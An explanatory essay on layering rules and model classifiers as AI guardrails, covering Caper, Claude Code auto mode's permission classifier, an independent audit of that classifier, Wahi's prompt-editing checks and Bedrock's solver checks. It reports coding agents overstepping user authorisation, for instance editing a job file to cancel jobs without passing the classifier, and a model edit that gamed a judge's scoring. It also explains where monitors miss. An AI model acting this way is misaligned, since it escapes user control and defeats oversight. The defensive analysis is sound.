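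At the earlier costs of $1 for a false alarm and $500 for a miss, the classifier alone costs the bank about $60,000 per million replies. Adding the list cuts this to about $30,000 if the errors are independent. If the list misses everything the classifier misses, adding it raises the cost to about $65,000.

### Why two guards miss the same things

Guards' errors are rarely independent, because some violations are hard for any guard to detect. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 violating replies are blunt, like "You should invest in our equity fund", and 200 are subtle, like "At your age, it would do better in our equity fund".

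| | Blunt replies (800) | Subtle replies (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the phrase list | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Missed by the classifier | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Missed by both | 3 | 72 | 75 |

The last row assumes that errors are independent within each group. Even with that assumption, the pair misses 7.5% of all violations, two and a half times the figure from simple multiplication. The bank can measure the overlap in misses directly by running the phrase list on replies that the classifier missed. Here the list would miss 75 of the 100, so judging it by its overall miss rate of 30% would overstate what it adds.

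Guards also share misses when the problem isn't in the text they read. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile determines what this command deletes. In one project it deletes only the old build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. A rule and a classifier that read only the request and the command receive identical text in both cases. If they are repeatable, each must be wrong about one of the projects, and running both doesn't help.

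Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that gives the guard better evidence. It handles each command in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records what the command does.
3. Code reduces the recording to a short report of the effects, which an LLM judge reads along with the user's request.
4. If the judge allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

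In one recorded case, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check which software packages a project needed. The script read a credentials file and tried to contact outside servers. Neither action was visible in the command, but both were in the report. The report was 3.4 KB, compared with 165 KB for the full recording.

To test Caper, Wu and colleagues hid harmful code inside the tools for 102 tasks and made a harmless version of each task with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked the command in one of the 102 harmless versions. Guards that judged the text tended to block both versions of a task or neither. Asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, whereas observing the effects reduced both.

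The test targets exactly the weakness that Caper addresses, so a second benchmark with more varied dangers is probably a fairer measure. On that benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems.

Caper has to keep the network off because it must be able to undo whatever a command does. The bank can't try out a payment and then take it back, but it can still give each guardrail different evidence. The message "I've put $40 back on your card" gives a classifier nothing to flag, but a rule that checks the payment records can detect that this is the customer's fifth $40 refund today.

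### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automatic checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in the spring of 2026, describes a sequence of rules and model judgements:

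1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits to files inside the project, and anything covered by the user's own narrow permissions. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
2. A fast classifier checks everything else, including shell commands. It answers yes or no with a single token, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
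3. If the fast check flags an action, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic found that including explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching agents that had overstepped. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it read only the actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

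Auto mode is an example of requiring both guards to agree, because it blocks an action that reaches the classifier only if both stages flag it. Anthropic's figures show the trade-off that the arithmetic predicts, with fewer false alarms but more misses.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
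| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions are those in which the agent was trying to help but did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

These figures also show how the reasoning stage performs by itself. For every 1,000 harmless actions, the fast stage flags 85, and the reasoning stage clears 81 of those, or about 95%. The fast stage flags 93.4% of the overeager actions, but the two stages together block only 83%, so the reasoning stage wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions it reviews (10.4 / 93.4). For the synthetic leaks, the same calculation gives about 4%.

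Whether the reasoning stage is worth adding depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much each kind of error costs. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reasoning stage would prevent about 80,900 false alarms per million actions but let through 104 more dangerous actions. At the bank's costs, it would save about $81,000 on false alarms and lose $52,000 on misses. The fast stage would do better alone if a miss cost more than about 780 times as much as a false alarm.

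False alarms also cause relatively little disruption in auto mode, because the agent receives the reason for each block and can usually find another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17% is imprecise. It corresponds to nine misses out of 52, with a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The reasoning stage can only raise the miss rate, because it can only release actions, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

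In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

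### Anthropic's later tests

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a much larger test. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

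Repetition seems to have been a large part of the problem. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

According to the announcement, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
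|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could have blocked a command, 110 commands (10.4%) would still have gone through, compared with 116 (11.0%) for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the joint miss rate would have been 9.5%. The testers added very little because they approved most requests and caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

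The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which makes the 89% hard to interpret.

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about each situation, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

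That result covers both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had kept secret. On the secret ones, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original miss rate on the secret attacks was also 12%, the new rate would be about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. The result also illustrates how code can usefully look up facts for a model to interpret.

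Another test provides little evidence about auto mode's effect because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to hijack coding agents with instructions planted in web pages and other material. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without any permission checks.

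Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests. It disclosed some of the weaknesses, including the 17% miss rate, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But independent tests should carry more weight with a buyer.

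### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests that left some room for interpretation. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people had jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%.

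Part of the explanation is that the classifier never saw many of these actions. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect. The file was inside the project, so the fixed rules allowed the edit without asking the classifier. Unauthorised edits of this kind accounted for 51 of the 142 unsafe actions. The classifier checked the other 91 and missed 64 of them, or 70%. The overall miss rate combines the two:

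share never checked + share checked × miss rate of the check = 36% + 64% × 70% ≈ 81%

Even a perfect classifier would have left a miss rate of 36%. The rule that allows edits is reasonable for source code, because developers can review and reverse changes to their files afterwards, but not for a file that controls running jobs. The bank would create the same gap if it let the assistant edit customer notes without a check and another program then issued refunds based on those notes.

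The remaining 70% miss rate is far above Anthropic's 17%, and the choice of cases explains much of the difference. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. The classifier doesn't read the results of the agent's searches, so it often lacked the information to identify a job's owner. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude unauthorised actions that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't comparable.

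Requests to delete old stored files also had a large influence on the result, producing 78 of the 115 misses, mostly through direct edits. Without those requests, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%. An LLM judge labeled which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would have lowered the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

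The model may also matter, because the agent in this study was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic had built the classifier on the same model. If both misread a request in the same way, the classifier would approve the agent's mistake. Ji and colleagues didn't test a different agent, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The classifier also wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, or 32%. Auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks.

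### Which guard has the last word?

In auto mode, a fixed rule can approve an action before any model evaluates it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, instead lets rules issue rejections that no model can overturn.

Wahi's system improves the written instructions for AI agents, most of which review contracts. One model proposes an edit to the instructions, and an LLM judge called the Teacher reviews it. Before the Teacher sees an edit, code checks four things:

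- The edit adds no more than one example.
- It makes no more than two changes, or five if another model has called for a larger restructuring.
- It doesn't tell the agent to open files, search the web or run commands.
- The edited instructions still load properly and ask for the same form of output.

The system applies an edit only if it passes all four checks and the Teacher approves. It then runs the edited agent on test cases and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls. Under Wahi's principle, a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval. The Teacher can still reject an edit that passed the mechanical checks, so either guard can block it.

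Wahi adopted this principle after an early prototype went wrong. A model had replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text that the software couldn't interpret, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the system selected the broken version as an improvement. Deterministic code supplied the default score, so the principle protects a system only if the rules are sound.

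Over about 50 rounds of editing, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 edits. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher had approved them, but they then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. As with Caper, these problems were found by observing effects rather than reading text, in this case by running the edited agent.

At least two of the other rejections occurred because the models' instructions conflicted with the code. The instructions allowed up to three new examples per edit, but the code rejected any edit with more than one.

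Wahi also says that code can't reliably correct some of a judge's mistakes. A judge can rank problems in the wrong order. In a contract test, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term that renewed automatically, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. A judge can also reject a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference answer. An agent and a human reviewer agreed that a clause didn't belong in a contract, but the judge failed the agent for leaving out an expected phrase. To correct these mistakes, code would have to understand which problem is worse or whether two explanations mean the same thing.

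But code can sometimes constrain how a judge works. Wahi rewrote a judge's scoring guide over several rounds without improving the judge. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 to 28 of 54 cases. This is only weak evidence that the judge agreed more with people, because the sample is small and a model produced 39 of the 54 sets of reference scores.

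The work is a report from one company's internal systems. It documents how the guards failed and what stopped some of the failures. Because it has no comparison group, we can't tell how much worse the results would have been if the Teacher had had the final say.

Guards don't have to run in order of authority. In Temporal's example of content moderation, the model classifies each message first and the rules run afterwards. A rule can change the classification to "block" but can never make it more lenient. One sample message contains "Great product!" and an invitation to email for a special deal. The model classifies it as safe, but a rule against email addresses blocks it. The software stores both the model's explanation and the rule's for auditors to see.

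Running the rules first takes less computation, because the model doesn't have to check replies that a rule has already blocked. Running both every time takes more computation but produces a record of every disagreement, which the bank could use to count the violations each guard catches that the other misses.

A rule that can override a model needs to be accurate. The refund limit can safely override the classifier, but the phrase list can't, because its false alarms would block replies that the classifier had correctly allowed. The bank could instead use the list only to send replies to an LLM judge. That would remove many of the list's false alarms but also release some replies that the list had correctly flagged, as auto mode's reasoning stage does.

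A wrong allow rule is more dangerous than a wrong block rule when no later check can correct the error. People complain about false alarms but may never notice misses, such as the file edits in the study by Ji and colleagues.

Auto mode now also has "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending private code to an outside service. Anthropic says the classifier should never approve these actions, even if the user asks for them. But a hard deny applies only after the classifier recognises that an action belongs in this category, so a wrong judgement can still let the action through.

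### Translating replies into logic

Rules and models can also work in sequence to reach a single verdict. A model translates a reply into logical statements, and a program called a solver checks whether they are consistent with a policy's rules. Amazon's Bedrock service includes a guard of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. The customer supplies a policy document, and software turns it into logical rules that people can review.

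The bank's refund policy could become this rule:

amount > 50 → approval_needed

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". Suppose the assistant writes, "Your $80 refund doesn't need approval." A model translates this as:

amount = 80, approval_needed = false

The solver then checks whether the rule and both statements can all be true. Since 80 is greater than 50, the rule requires approval_needed to be true, but it is false in the reply. The reply therefore contradicts the policy, and the guard blocks it.

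A solver can also determine whether a claim must be true under the policy. For "Your $80 refund needs approval", it keeps the amount at 80 and searches for a way to satisfy the rule with approval_needed set to false. There isn't one, so the claim follows from the policy. "Your refund will arrive by Friday" could be true or false without breaking the rule. The bank has to decide whether to release replies that the policy neither confirms nor contradicts.

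Checking a reply with a solver has advantages over asking an LLM judge. Given the same statements, a correctly built solver reaches the same correct conclusion each time, and it can identify the rule that a reply contradicts. It can also work through dozens of interdependent conditions, where a judge might overlook one.

But the solver's verdict depends on how accurately the model translates the reply. Suppose the assistant writes, "Your $80 refund is on its way, and nobody has to sign it off." If the model fails to translate "sign it off" as a claim about approval, the solver receives only the amount. The amount alone doesn't contradict the rule, so the guard allows the reply.

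Errors in translating the policy are easier to catch than errors in translating replies, because nobody can read the translation of every reply. If the software turned "above $50" into "amount ≥ 50", the guard would wrongly require approval for every $50 refund, but a compliance officer could find that mistake by reading the rules once.

The chance of a translation error also grows with the number of claims. If a model mistranslates 5% of claims, independently, a reply with four claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^4). Not every error changes the verdict, but the solver can't correct any of them. The translation can also vary from run to run, so a guard with a repeatable solver may still give the same reply different verdicts.

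The bank could have two models translate each reply and accept the result only if the translations agree. This would catch many random errors, but not a phrase that both models mistranslate in the same way. When the translations disagree, the guard has no valid verdict, and the bank has to treat the disagreement like any other failed check.

The method helps very little with investment advice, because a model would still have to decide whether a reply gives personal advice before the solver could apply a rule.

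A solver that checks a reply only against the policy can also pass a false claim. The reply "A member of staff has approved your $80 refund" is consistent with the policy even if nobody approved the refund. The bank can catch this by having code read the approval status from the database and give it to the solver as a fact, which the false claim would then contradict.
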